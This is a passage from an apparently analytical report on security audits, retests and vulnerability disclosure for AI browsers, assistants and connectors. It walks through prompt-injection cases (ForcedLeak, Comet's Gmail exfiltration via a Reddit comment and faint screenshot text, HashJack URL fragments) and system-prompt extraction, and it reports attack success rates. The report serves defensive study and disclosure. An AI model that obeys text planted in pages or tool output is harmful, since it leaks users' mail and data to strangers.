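To find variants of a flaw, an auditor starts with the check that was missing and looks for other places that lack it. After ForcedLeak, an auditor would look for other expired domains on any allowlist, other forms that pass strangers' text to an agent, and other outgoing routes that the new control doesn't cover. The original flaw can be in a competitor's product. Ravia, whose team had found EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak and said that many other agent platforms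 were open to the same kind of attack.

That warning proved correct in April 2026, when OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) described flaws that Capsule Security had found in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Attackers could use public forms to extract company data, and both vendors released patches. ForcedLeak had already exploited public forms in Agentforce, so a search for variants in 2025 should have covered them.

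Salesforce applied another fix widely. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, on 14 August 2025 it began requiring confirmation before Agentforce changed a customer's contact details. Eleven days later it extended the rule to all its standard actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. The hosted fix did not cover actions that customers had built themselves, so they had to add the confirmation to those.

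A retest should repeat the original attack, try it with different wording, and cover the related paths found in the search for variants. It should also confirm that permitted tasks still work, because a defence can block harmless content too. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best general model they tested as a detector, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Perplexity's specialised text detector wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4%, depending on the form of the page. If Ana's assistant refused to read one harmless page in seven, she might well switch the protection off.

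Each test then becomes part of the checks for later releases. Google does this for Chrome with automated systems that create hostile test sites, and uses the attack success rate to see whether an engineering change has weakened a defence. Some tests also need to run on a schedule, because a test that runs only when the assistant's own code changes would miss problems that start elsewhere. For example, the domain in ForcedLeak lapsed because of a missed registration, and a supplier can change the software on a subdomain at any time.

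### What vendors document and what outsiders infer

Vendors publish more about their designs than about their audit results. Google has described its limits for Chrome and how it tests them, but Parker's account gives no success rates for the attacks. Salesforce stated in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that by September 2024 it had run 19 internal and two external exercises in which testers attacked its AI products. The results it reported concern toxic, biased or unsafe output. They don't show whether anyone tested which outside domains an agent could send data to, so ForcedLeak isn't evidence that such a test failed. Salesforce called its new confirmation rule proactive and has not linked it to Noma's report, which came out less than a month before the change.

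Outsiders have to work out a product's rules from its behaviour. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the assistants in seven browsers in January and February 2026. They put test pages on two domains, embedded one page in the other, and asked each assistant to read or act across the boundary. They used their own accounts and no real people's data. This approach separates the question of whether the assistant can cross the boundary from whether hostile text can persuade it to, while a full attack tests both at once.

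The researchers carried out a full attack in OpenAI's Atlas browser and stole test data. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave the assistant enough access for the same theft if a prompt injection succeeded. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer because they could do less. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome because a browser extension can insert code into web pages.

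The Chrome result came about two months after Parker had described a design in which the model would not see frames from unrelated sites. The simpler first version might explain the difference, or the researchers might have tested a part of Gemini in Chrome that the limits didn't cover. Only Google can say which. An outside test can also show that access is possible more easily than it can confirm that access is blocked. If an assistant doesn't read the embedded page, the browser may have withheld it, or the model may have refused a request that it might follow if worded differently.

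Not all vendors accepted this kind of evidence. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic had not answered by April 2026. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end attack, although the published paper demonstrates one on Atlas. Under such a rule, a researcher who finds an open path between two sites must also break the model's defences before the vendor will look at the path.

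## What audits establish, and how soon they go out of date

Suppose a vendor offers Ana's employer an audit as evidence that its AI assistant is safe. The audit can show what testers tried on one version of the product and what happened. The employer also needs to know whether the vendor fixed the problems the testers found and whether the product on sale still resembles the version they tested, neither of which a buyer could have learned about Comet.

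### Comet after its audit

In April 2025, before Comet launched, Trail of Bits showed that a hostile web page could make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to a stranger. Three months later, Chaikin and Sahib at Brave used a Reddit comment to make the assistant take a login code from a user's Gmail and post it publicly, which was enough for a stranger to take over the user's Perplexity account.

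| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Trail of Bits tests Comet |
| 25 July 2025 | Brave reports the Reddit attack |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and puts in a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave's retest shows the fix is incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | In another retest, the flaw appears to be fixed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, then finds the fix still incomplete and reports the problem again |
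| 1 October | Brave reports a second route, through screenshots |
| 21 October | Brave publishes the second route |
| 20 February 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its account of the audit |

Brave's July finding was the kind of attack the auditors had tested. Both attacks began with a request for a summary and ended with Gmail data reaching a stranger. In both, Comet failed to check whether the user's request called for a visit to Gmail and whether private text could go to the place the assistant was sending it. In Brave's attack, though, the text was on a site the attacker didn't own, and the data left in a public reply instead of a request to the attacker's server. If Perplexity had only replayed the auditors' five attacks after its repairs, all five could have failed even though other attacks could still get data from Gmail. Without published retest results, outsiders can't tell whether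 the repairs were too narrow or a later change undid them.

According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said of the August disclosure, "This vulnerability is fixed," and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it. Brave later said in an update that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. Both statements could be true if Perplexity meant only the attack Brave had demonstrated. A buyer would care more about the whole class of attacks, and PPC Land noted that Perplexity had not published a list of the flaws it had fixed and the design problems that remained.

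Comet lets users take a screenshot and ask about it. In October, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that text too faint for a person to notice reached the model as if it were part of the user's question. Comet needed to treat any text it recovered from an image as untrusted. Brave gave no date for a fix. Trail of Bits' published account doesn't mention screenshots, so it's unclear whether the auditors tested them.

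Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* lists a different kind of flaw, in which a wildcard in the rule for who may message Comet's extension led to full control of the agent. Koi found much the same mistake in Claude's extension. Trail of Bits' published findings on Comet all concern prompt injection, so a buyer could not have used them to rule out this kind of flaw.

The audit was probably worth the money to Perplexity, which learned about five working attacks before its browser had any users. It was much less useful to buyers, because the findings came out ten months after the tests, too late for anyone choosing a browser in the summer of 2025.

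### How quickly connectors change

An audit also goes out of date when a connected service changes, even if the assistant doesn't. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors, or 37%, changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June 2026. The company counted these kinds of change:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
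| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what input they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permissions requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting | 21 |
| Tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |
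| Connectors that gained a new place to display output | 8 |

The 37% is not the share of connectors whose permissions changed. Slack's connector went from one permission to 34, Dropbox's went from none to eight, and the connector for Brex, a finance company, gained 16. If PromptArmor counted these the same way as its total, these three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new permissions, and at most 32 connectors, about 1% of the sample, could have gained permissions.

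New tools may matter more than new permissions. Under OAuth, a connector normally needs the user's approval for a new permission, but a new tool can use a permission that Ana granted months ago. If she let a connector edit her documents to correct spelling, its developer could later add a tool that deletes them. During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, and the number that could write data rose from three to ten. PromptArmor says such changes rarely come with a notification or a new request for consent.

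A less noticeable change was to the instructions in Aleph's connector, which began directing the assistant to send feedback to Aleph whenever one of the connector's tools gave a poor result. PromptArmor points out that the feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. This might be ordinary quality control, but it is also a new route for data to leave, which an auditor in April would not have listed.

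PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, and it discloses little about its methods. It describes the 2,517 connectors in its sample as already live, but the two directories together listed 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. The sample must therefore include connectors that were added or removed during the study, so the 37% isn't a six-week rate for a fixed group. The listed changes total 3,937, or about one every 15 minutes over six weeks, so the nine-minute figure in the title must include other kinds of change. These problems don't disprove the finding, but most of the changes may have been harmless improvements.

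A second study, with a more transparent method, found slower change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official public list of MCP servers for 89 days. Only 11.9% of the records and 3.3% of the short descriptions changed within 30 days. Three quarters of the servers observed at least ten times never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. The two studies measured different things, however. Bharti compared developers' registry entries, not the tools the servers actually offered, so a server could have gained a dozen tools without affecting the result.

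Bharti's study also shows why a headline such as "every nine minutes" is of little use to a buyer. In a typical day, about 1.47% of the records changed. If changes had hit servers at random, about 36% of the records would have changed within a month (1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30). The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers kept changing.

The tools behind the records seem less stable. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that, by the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

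The more connectors a user has, the more likely it is that at least one will change soon after an audit. If PromptArmor's 37% figure is accurate and connectors change independently, a user with four connectors has an 84% chance that at least one changes within six weeks (1 − 0.63^4). An audit of the paths between those four services would then describe a slightly different product from the one in use, though the change would not necessarily make the product less safe.

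### What OpenAI and Anthropic check before listing a connector

Connectors can change this much because neither directory freezes what a connector does. OpenAI lists connectors as part of plugins, which can also contain written instructions for the assistant. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity and their control of the server's domain. They must also provide a test account, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not.

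One of OpenAI's sample requests for the second group asks for notes from a workspace the user can't access. This is weaker than an authorisation test, because if the assistant declines, the reviewer records the expected result without learning whether the server would have refused. A proper test would send the request straight to the server, as the auditor does when presenting another customer's handle. The developer also chooses the test cases, and few developers would choose one they expected to fail.

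OpenAI's system for handling later changes is stronger. It scans each server daily and compares the tools with the versions it has published. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks, and if a changed description fails, users keep the old one. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, moving the server to another origin requires a new plugin. This removes one easy way to replace a reviewed service with a different one.

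The daily scan reads the server's descriptions of its tools, while the assistant's requests go to the live server. OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and developers can change the server's code without a new review if the published description still fits. A search tool could therefore start recording every query, or stop checking who owns a document, without the scan detecting a change.

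OpenAI has reasons not to review everything again. Under an earlier system, described in the forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, the tool list stayed locked until OpenAI approved a new version. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, developers complained that approvals took weeks or months, and one was putting off small improvements because they feared another 90-day wait. Such delays also hold up security fixes. Automated checks on each tool are a sensible compromise, as long as buyers don't mistake them for an audit.

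Anthropic labels listed connectors as either Community or Verified. A Community connector has passed an automated scan for compliance with Anthropic's policies. For a Verified connector, reviewers have also run a functional test of each tool, but Anthropic says verification "isn't a security audit". If Ana grants access, a Community connector's tools get the same access to her data as a Verified connector's.

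The review does include some useful security rules. Anthropic rejects tools that combine reading and writing, as well as tool descriptions that contain unrelated instructions for Claude. Each tool must carry a label saying whether it only reads data or can change it. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user each time, so a wrong label could remove the confirmation step that would have stopped a stranger's instruction.

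Once a connector is listed, Anthropic lets developers add or change its tools without resubmitting it. A reviewer has to approve only the tool names on the directory page. Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its directory policy, but its developer guidance, unlike OpenAI's rules, gives no schedule for checking changed tools. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in tool behaviour, which would be hard for Ana because she may never see the list of tools.

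### Google's outside assessment and Microsoft's permission test

Google has a stricter process for apps that want restricted permissions, such as access to Gmail. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an independent assessment if the app can access the data these permissions cover from or through a server. Most hosted assistants with a Gmail connector would meet that condition. The app must pass a new assessment at least every 12 months, and Google may require one sooner if the app adds a restricted permission that the last assessment didn't cover.

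Google's *Security Assessment* describes a check on whether an app can handle data securely and delete it on request. The requirements come from a general standard for web applications maintained by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Khalil, who writes for the security company DeepStrike, says the check now has two levels. At the lower level, the developer tests the app and an authorised laboratory reviews the testing, while at the higher level the laboratory tests the app itself. Google decides which level an app needs, so a buyer should ask which one the vendor passed.

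Of these reviews, only this one has a fixed expiry date and an outside assessor. It could well catch a server that gives one customer another's mail, but it is less likely to discover that text in a hotel review can lead an assistant into a user's mailbox. The App Defense Alliance runs the scheme that Google uses, and the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026) stated in May that assessments designed for AI applications were still under development. An assistant can therefore pass with every server properly secured and still follow instructions written by a stranger.

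| Review | Who tests | Against what | When it happens again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI directory | OpenAI's automated checks and reviewers, using the developer's test cases | OpenAI's plugin rules | Daily scans of tools; new review for a new plugin version |
| Anthropic, Community | Anthropic's automated scan | Anthropic's directory policy | No resubmission for changed tools; "ongoing" reviews |
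| Anthropic, Verified | Anthropic's reviewers, who try each tool | The same policy | As for Community |
| Google restricted data | Developer with laboratory review, or laboratory | Standard based on OWASP's | At least every 12 months; possibly when the app adds a restricted permission |

Microsoft has separate checks for apps in its store, and a voluntary certification that developers renew each year. It has also published a test that is closer to an authorisation check than a directory review is. Microsoft used the same prompt to ask Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarize a particular SharePoint file, and varied the conditions on the file. Microsoft sells one of the four products and chose the conditions, so a buyer should repeat the test before relying on the comparison. The method is sound, though, because the file's permissions determine in advance what each assistant should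 do.

The test also showed that permissions can quickly go out of date. Some ChatGPT and Gemini connectors copy files in advance and apply SharePoint's permissions as of the last synchronisation. If Ana's manager removes her access to a file at noon, an assistant that last synchronised at nine may still summarise it for her. An annual assessment could confirm that permissions carry over correctly and still miss this delay. Microsoft dated its results 18 May 2026 and warned that the products might change.

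### What a SOC 2 report covers

Vendors often answer a buyer's security questions with a SOC 2 report, which follows a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accountant examines whether the vendor's controls meet criteria for security and, if the vendor chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls as of one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

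The vendor describes its own system and lists its own controls. One control might be removing departing employees' access within a day, which the accountant would check against a sample of departures. Another might be an annual penetration test, in which hired testers attack the product. The accountant would confirm that the test took place and that someone dealt with the findings, but would not normally repeat the test. Ana's employer could read the whole report without learning whether the testers had tried to reach a mailbox from a hotel page.

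Such a report can still reveal that too many of the vendor's staff can read stored mail, or that nobody reviews code changes. Testing the assistant from outside would show neither problem. But the vendor can leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, which usually doesn't cover third-party connectors either. The report also describes a period that has ended. Vendors often cover the months since then with their own letter, which no accountant has tested.

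AI assistants also make logs less reliable. A post from United Nations University warns that auditors will attribute the Comet browser's actions to the human user, because it acts through that person's login. A control such as "only Ana opens Ana's mail" could pass every check even while a stranger's text was directing her assistant. For the log to be useful, the vendor would have to record which actions the assistant took and what it had been reading at the time.

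### Periodic audits, continuous tests and limits in the design

People disagree about how to spend additional money on assurance. Periodic audits by people can find routes nobody has thought to list. Trail of Bits found the path from a web page to Gmail before any user had reported it, and no directory scan would have found it. But such audits take skilled people's time, and if they were yearly, the changes PromptArmor counted would go unexamined for months.

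Auditors with a limited budget can audit the most changeable connectors more often, and PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to predict future ones. Bharti tested that idea on registry descriptions, and it worked poorly. Servers whose descriptions had changed before were nearly five times as likely as others to change again. But rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any history of such changes, and about half of the new changes were on newly arrived servers.

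Bharti recommends storing a hash of each description (a short code that changes whenever the text does) and rechecking a server as soon as its hash changes. Periodic sweeps of the whole registry would catch the rest. The registry had about 39 description changes a day among almost 19,000 servers, which is a manageable number for software to check. The strongest argument for continuous tests is that they can run every time something changes, as soon as it does. A test for scripted clicks would have caught that flaw in each of the eight releases of Claude's extension in which Anthropic left it.

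Continuous tests still cover only what they are set up to check. OpenAI's daily scan covers tool definitions, and Bharti's method covers even less text. The attack generator described in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* covers more, and might have found Brave's Reddit variant. But even if it found no attack that reached Gmail, one might still exist.

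The third approach is to limit what the assistant can do even when a stranger's text has deceived the model. This avoids the weakness that *Building Browser Agents* finds in filters. If the product's code cannot send mail to an unlisted address, the hotel review can't make the assistant send it there, however persuasive the review is. The evidence for such limits is mostly this kind of reasoning, plus the long record of attacks on products that lacked them.

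Limits can also have holes. Anthropic designed the tool that Claude uses to open web pages so that attackers couldn't use it to carry private data out. Willison (2026), who had admired the design, reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a way through it. Engineers can correct a definite mistake like this and then test for it, but they may have nothing so specific to repair when a model follows an instruction it should have ignored.

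A limit can also fail because it restricts the wrong thing. For ChatGPT's research feature, OpenAI once accepted only connectors with two functions, search and fetch. Neither function changes anything, but Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* showed that data from one source could still reach another, because a search query sends text to whoever runs the server. If the assistant searches a stranger's connector for a phrase from a user's email, the stranger receives the phrase. Each connector could pass its own review, since the leak exists only when both are connected. A useful limit would restrict which text may go into a query, however the tool is labeled.

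### Why a success rate of zero does not settle authorisation

Vendors increasingly publish the share of prompt injection attacks that succeed against their products. These figures are useful for comparing two versions of a product under the same attacks. They have several weaknesses as evidence about an authorisation boundary, and the easiest to quantify is the limited sample size. If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 0.29% for 1,024 attacks. If 10,000 people's assistants read the same hostile review, that rate would mean about 29 victims.

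The calculation assumes that real attackers draw their attacks from the same collection as the testers, and they don't. Chen and colleagues gave their automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the unchanged instruction. The results for four of the seven models were:

| Model | Unchanged instructions | After revision | After revision, attacks that change something |
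|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |

The first column understates the danger and puts the models in the wrong order. A buyer who relied on it would have chosen GPT-5.5 over Sonnet 5, although the revised attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 more than twice as often. Kimi K2 had the second-lowest rate in the first column and the highest in the second. The last column covers attacks that tried to alter files, messages or other data, not just the model's answer. These are closer to the theft of Ana's mail. Sonnet 5 resisted them much better, but a 7.90% success rate is still far too high for a mailbox.

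A detector's score can mislead in a similar way. Of the planted instructions that a model followed during a task, the same model recognised 74% as attacks in a separate test. The score also depends on the test pages. The Decoder reported that adding three harmless passages that resembled instructions cut detection accuracy from 90% to 81% in an earlier Perplexity test.

Better tests would reduce these problems, but an attack rate would still measure only how often a model obeys a stranger's text. An authorisation check tests whether the product refuses a request from someone who lacks permission, whatever the model does. Even if the model resisted every hostile web page and scored zero, Ben could still collect Ana's mail from a server that never checks who owns it. Anthropic's zero for Opus 5 likewise does not cover fake clicks from another extension.

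If an auditor signed in as Ben gets Ana's record, that single case is enough to show that the access check is missing. A refusal is good evidence that the server will refuse the same request tomorrow, as long as nobody changes the code or settings, but it doesn't show whether Ben could get the record by another route.

Some paths have no such check to test. When Ana asks the assistant to compare hotel reviews with her booking, it has her permission to read both, and the model's judgement may be the only thing that keeps the reviews from influencing what it does with her mail. In that case, the best evidence is the rate at which test attacks succeed, and the vendor should say who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the writers had and whether they could revise their attacks.

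## Who is told: public records, shared components and legal duties

Buyers waited ten months to learn what the auditors had found in Comet. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, its customers may never hear of it. Ana's assistant works as before, she has nothing to install, and perhaps only the vendor and one researcher know that a stranger could have read her mail last month.

### The dispute over announcing a hosted fix

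Cloud providers used to announce a flaw only when customers had to do something about it. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) describes the reasoning that customers with no update to install needed no more information to stay secure. Security staff at Ana's employer may look after hundreds of hosted services, and reading about flaws already fixed leaves them less time for the ones they still have to patch. A notice can also point attackers to related flaws, as the published account of EchoLeak may have done with Copilot's image allowlist.

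The argument for a public record is that fixing a flaw stops new attacks but doesn't undo old ones. Ana's employer might want to search its logs, replace passwords that were in her messages, or delete instructions an attacker had planted in the assistant's memory. Security Point Break (2026) made this argument about eight flaws in Microsoft's cloud services: "Microsoft patched the problem. You own the exposure." The flaws were announced in May 2026 with no action for customers to take. Nobody had published attack code or reported a real attack for any of the eight, so most customers who searched would probably have found nothing.

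Researchers also need records to see whether a vendor keeps making the same mistake. The Stack's *Microsoft pushes patches for a trio of critical Azure vulnerabilities* says researchers have long complained about the big cloud providers' silence. According to Kovacs's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, the security company Wiz has kept its own database of cloud flaws since 2022, and the database had nearly 200 entries by late 2024.

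The objection about wasted time is easy to answer. Microsoft added a column to its update guide showing whether customers need to act, so they can filter out entries that require no action. The worry about related flaws is a good reason to delay a notice while the vendor searches for them, but not to withhold it permanently.

A public record of a flaw can be nearly useless to customers. Microsoft's entry for CoSnitch, for example, gave almost no help to anyone who still had planted instructions in Copilot's memory. A more useful entry would list the dates the flaw was open, the connectors an attacker could have reached through it, and the traces an attack would leave in the customer's logs.

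### The CVE Program's rules for hosted services

The CVE Program authorises several hundred organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers (CVEs) to security flaws. Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products. A 2019 rule allowed a cloud flaw to have a CVE if fixing it required action from customers or others in the industry. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) shows that the company at that time used CVEs mainly to tell people what action to take.

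The program dropped that restriction in May 2024. The current version, CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. These rules matter most for hosted assistants:

- A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor needs to act or assess the risk.
- A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI.
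- The record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every known affected product exists only as a hosted service.
- A CNA must offer a way to request a CVE that is free of terms restricting the work of assigning and publishing it.

A flaw that exposes Ana's mailbox meets the first rule even if she doesn't need to take any action. But that rule uses "should", which marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a vendor can decline without breaking the rules.

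A vendor that declines to assign a number to a flaw doesn't necessarily keep it out of the record. The vendor has the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses, fails to answer within 72 hours, or has announced in advance that it won't assign a number, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation must have another CNA assign the number. This helps when a researcher has published the flaw, but not when the vendor's own staff find and quietly repair it, because nobody outside knows to request a number.

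The requirement for unrestricted CVE requests is new and could affect bug bounties. Some vendors forbid researchers to discuss a flaw without the company's permission. If a vendor accepted CVE requests only through a bounty with this condition, it would lose its right to decide on them first.

Some CNAs seem to have been slow to adopt the newer rules. In January 2026 a contributor to the Full Disclosure mailing list complained that two CVEs for a hosted product were no longer eligible, although the vendor had acknowledged the flaws. Art, another contributor, replied that the records could have stayed public with the hosted-service tag, and that this would have been better.

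The rules also affect how a report should describe a prompt injection. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detector generally doesn't count as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor implemented it wrongly. A newly worded hotel review that gets past Ana's filter might therefore not get a CVE, while the lack of any check before the assistant sends her mail probably would. If a vendor's fix is incomplete, the CNA may assign a new CVE number or keep the old one. If it keeps the old one, a customer who has already marked that number as fixed could easily miss the second fix.

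### What cloud and AI vendors publish

Microsoft promised in June 2024 to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. The promise has covered flaws that Microsoft found in its own testing, such as three critical Azure flaws from 2025 that The Stack describes.

Google Cloud later made a similar commitment, and Amazon's cloud business also issues CVEs for its services. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a critical flaw from July 2026 in repositories used by three of its data products. The servers didn't check authorisation properly when someone created a repository, so one customer could potentially take over another's. Google had already fixed the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything, but they could read what had gone wrong.

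In another notice, Google Cloud reports that its HTTP Connector lacked an authorisation check, which let a signed-in attacker use a service account they had no right to and take over a project. Google fixed the flaw on 11 December 2025. The CVE has a 2026 number, which suggests that customers heard about the flaw at least three weeks after the fix.

OpenAI discloses flaws in installed and hosted software differently. Its Atlas browser once gave every website under openai.com access to privileged browser functions, so a weakness in the company's public forum could expose a user's browsing history. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11326* lists the repaired version, which restricts those functions to sites under chatgpt.com. The new rule still uses a wildcard, so its safety depends on every site under chatgpt.com. The flaw in ChatGPT's hosted, shared package service, which let one customer send commands to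 another's session, has no known CVE, and users learned about it from Check Point.

OpenAI could argue that a flaw needs no CVE record if it can be repaired on OpenAI's servers without users doing anything, which is a different reason from the product being hosted. But the CVE Program recommends a record for any flaw with the potential for significant harm, and control of another customer's connected tools seems to qualify. OpenAI's policy also covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security processes, so it makes no commitment about those its own staff find.

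Anthropic has been able to issue its own CVEs since 28 July 2026. Callahan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that this authority covers services as well as software. Claude Code and Claude Desktop had CVEs by then, but the flaw in Claude's browser extension that Forever Security published in September still had no CVE. The argument that hosted fixes need no notice doesn't explain the omission, because users install the extension.

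Anthropic publishes more about flaws it finds in other people's software. By 2 November, it had counted 5,087 findings reported to open-source projects, 629 of them patched, and 733 published identifiers or advisories. It also keeps a public ledger of hashes, short codes computed from its findings, so that readers can later check the details against what it recorded. AI vendors could do the same with reports about their own hosted products. Posting a hash on the day a report arrives would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and once the vendor published the report, anyone could see how long the repair had taken.

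| Vendor | Practice for flaws in hosted products |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | CVE for critical cloud flaws, even if customers need not act |
| Google Cloud | CVE and public bulletin for critical flaws |
| OpenAI | Generally no CVE for flaws on its servers |
| Anthropic | Can assign CVEs to flaws in its services, but its disclosure policy leaves publication to its discretion |

### When one flaw affects several vendors

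If the sentence that deceives Ana's assistant also deceives a rival company's, the researcher usually has to tell both companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Researchers usually have to tell suppliers too. Koi, for example, reported the CAPTCHA flaw behind ShadowPrompt to Arkose Labs. Under CVE rules, if a vendor and the maker of a component it uses are both CNAs, a vendor that learns of a flaw in the component must notify the maker and let it assign the CVE number.

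The CVE Program is running a six-month trial of a similar arrangement for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires the AI company to notify the supplier before publishing. If the supplier isn't a CNA, it may choose one, and the AI company can assign the CVE number itself after 72 hours if nobody else has.

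Vendors judged a report of HashJack, a flaw in several AI browsers, very differently. A web address can end with a fragment, a # sign followed by text that normally tells the browser which part of the page to show. Browsers don't send the fragment to the website, but the affected ones passed it to their AI assistants without treating it as untrusted. A link to a legitimate site could therefore carry an attacker's instructions that the site's owner never saw. Browsers could fix this by removing the fragment from what they give the assistant or by marking it as untrusted.

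Cato Networks (2025), the security company that found the HashJack flaw, reported it to Google on 23 August 2025. An engineer reproduced it two days later, and Google rated its severity low. At Google's direction, Cato filed a second report with the abuse team on 1 October, and two days later the team marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Perplexity rated the same flaw critical and fixed it in November, and Microsoft fixed it in late October, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Cato published on 25 November, 94 days after its first report to Google, when Gemini in Chrome was still affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *HashJack Indirect Prompt Injection Weaponizes Websites* reports that the technique didn't work on Claude for Chrome or Atlas.

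The disagreement may partly reflect differences between the products. An assistant that can open web addresses and send data to them is more dangerous than one that can only write a misleading answer. Still, users of all three browsers had the same reason to want to know that a link to a trusted site could change their assistant's answers.

The order of the repairs created a problem that no single vendor could solve. If Microsoft had announced its fix in October, it might have exposed Comet's users before Perplexity was ready, but if everyone had waited for Google, the flaw might never have been announced. A shared publication date that no vendor can block by refusing to act would avoid both outcomes. A coordinator can propose that date, tell each vendor how the others' repairs are progressing, and keep the group from growing unnecessarily. It can't force a repair, but Google might have looked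 at the flaw again if a neutral party had told it that Perplexity considered the flaw critical.

CERT/CC's Vultron model is a protocol for organising such cases. It separately tracks what each participant has decided about the report, whether the group has an embargo, and what has happened to the flaw, such as whether a fix is ready or attacks have begun. At the end of October 2025, it would have listed Microsoft's status for HashJack as "fix deployed", Perplexity's as "accepted" and Google's as "closed", with the flaw still unknown to the public. Under the model, an embargo should end when the flaw becomes public, and should not continue once attack code or real attacks appear. Using the model for HashJack would have given everyone the same information about the case, but would not have settled which vendor was right.

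Shared protocols also raise the question of who is responsible for a flaw. An assistant can connect to an MCP server by starting it as a program on the user's computer. Researchers found that the official software kits could run commands built from user-controlled input without restricting them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". Something has to start the server, and each application can limit what it will start. But when many products omit that limit, a safer default in the shared kits would protect more people than asking every developer to add one.

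Under the CVE rules, the test for this disagreement is whether there is a secure way to use the protocol. If there is, each known vulnerable product needs its own CVE; otherwise, the protocol gets a single one. Anthropic's position implies that there is a secure way, in which case Ana's employer would have to look up every product it uses.

### CERT/CC and The Librarian

The Librarian is an assistant that manages its users' email, calendars and documents through services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard found that the assistant's tool for fetching web pages would also open addresses inside the vendor's network. Anyone with an account could use it to reach an administrator's login page and lists of running programs. The tool should have refused every address that wasn't public, as Chrome now does for addresses its model generates.

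The vendor was notified on 6 November 2025, and CERT/CC published *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) 71 days later, on 16 January. By then the vendor had fixed the flaws, withdrawn the affected tools and handed web retrieval to another company. The note lists four CVEs, and the CVE Program's record for one of them, *CVE-2026-0612* (2026), shows that CERT/CC assigned the number itself. A small company's flaws can therefore enter the public record even if it doesn't run a CVE programme.

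CERT/CC also listed two ways to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, with CERT/CC case numbers but no CVEs. The vendor replied that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model". Microsoft takes a similar position on system prompts.

The note describes the flaws clearly but is less helpful to someone who had connected a mailbox. It warns that an attacker could have stolen credentials from the vendor's systems, but gives no dates for the exposure and no advice about renewing connections. Its status column lists the vendor as "Unknown" for every flaw, although the text says they are all fixed. CERT/CC named only one vendor, so the case shows how a coordinator can publish a hosted fix, but not how well one would manage a dispute like HashJack.

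### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

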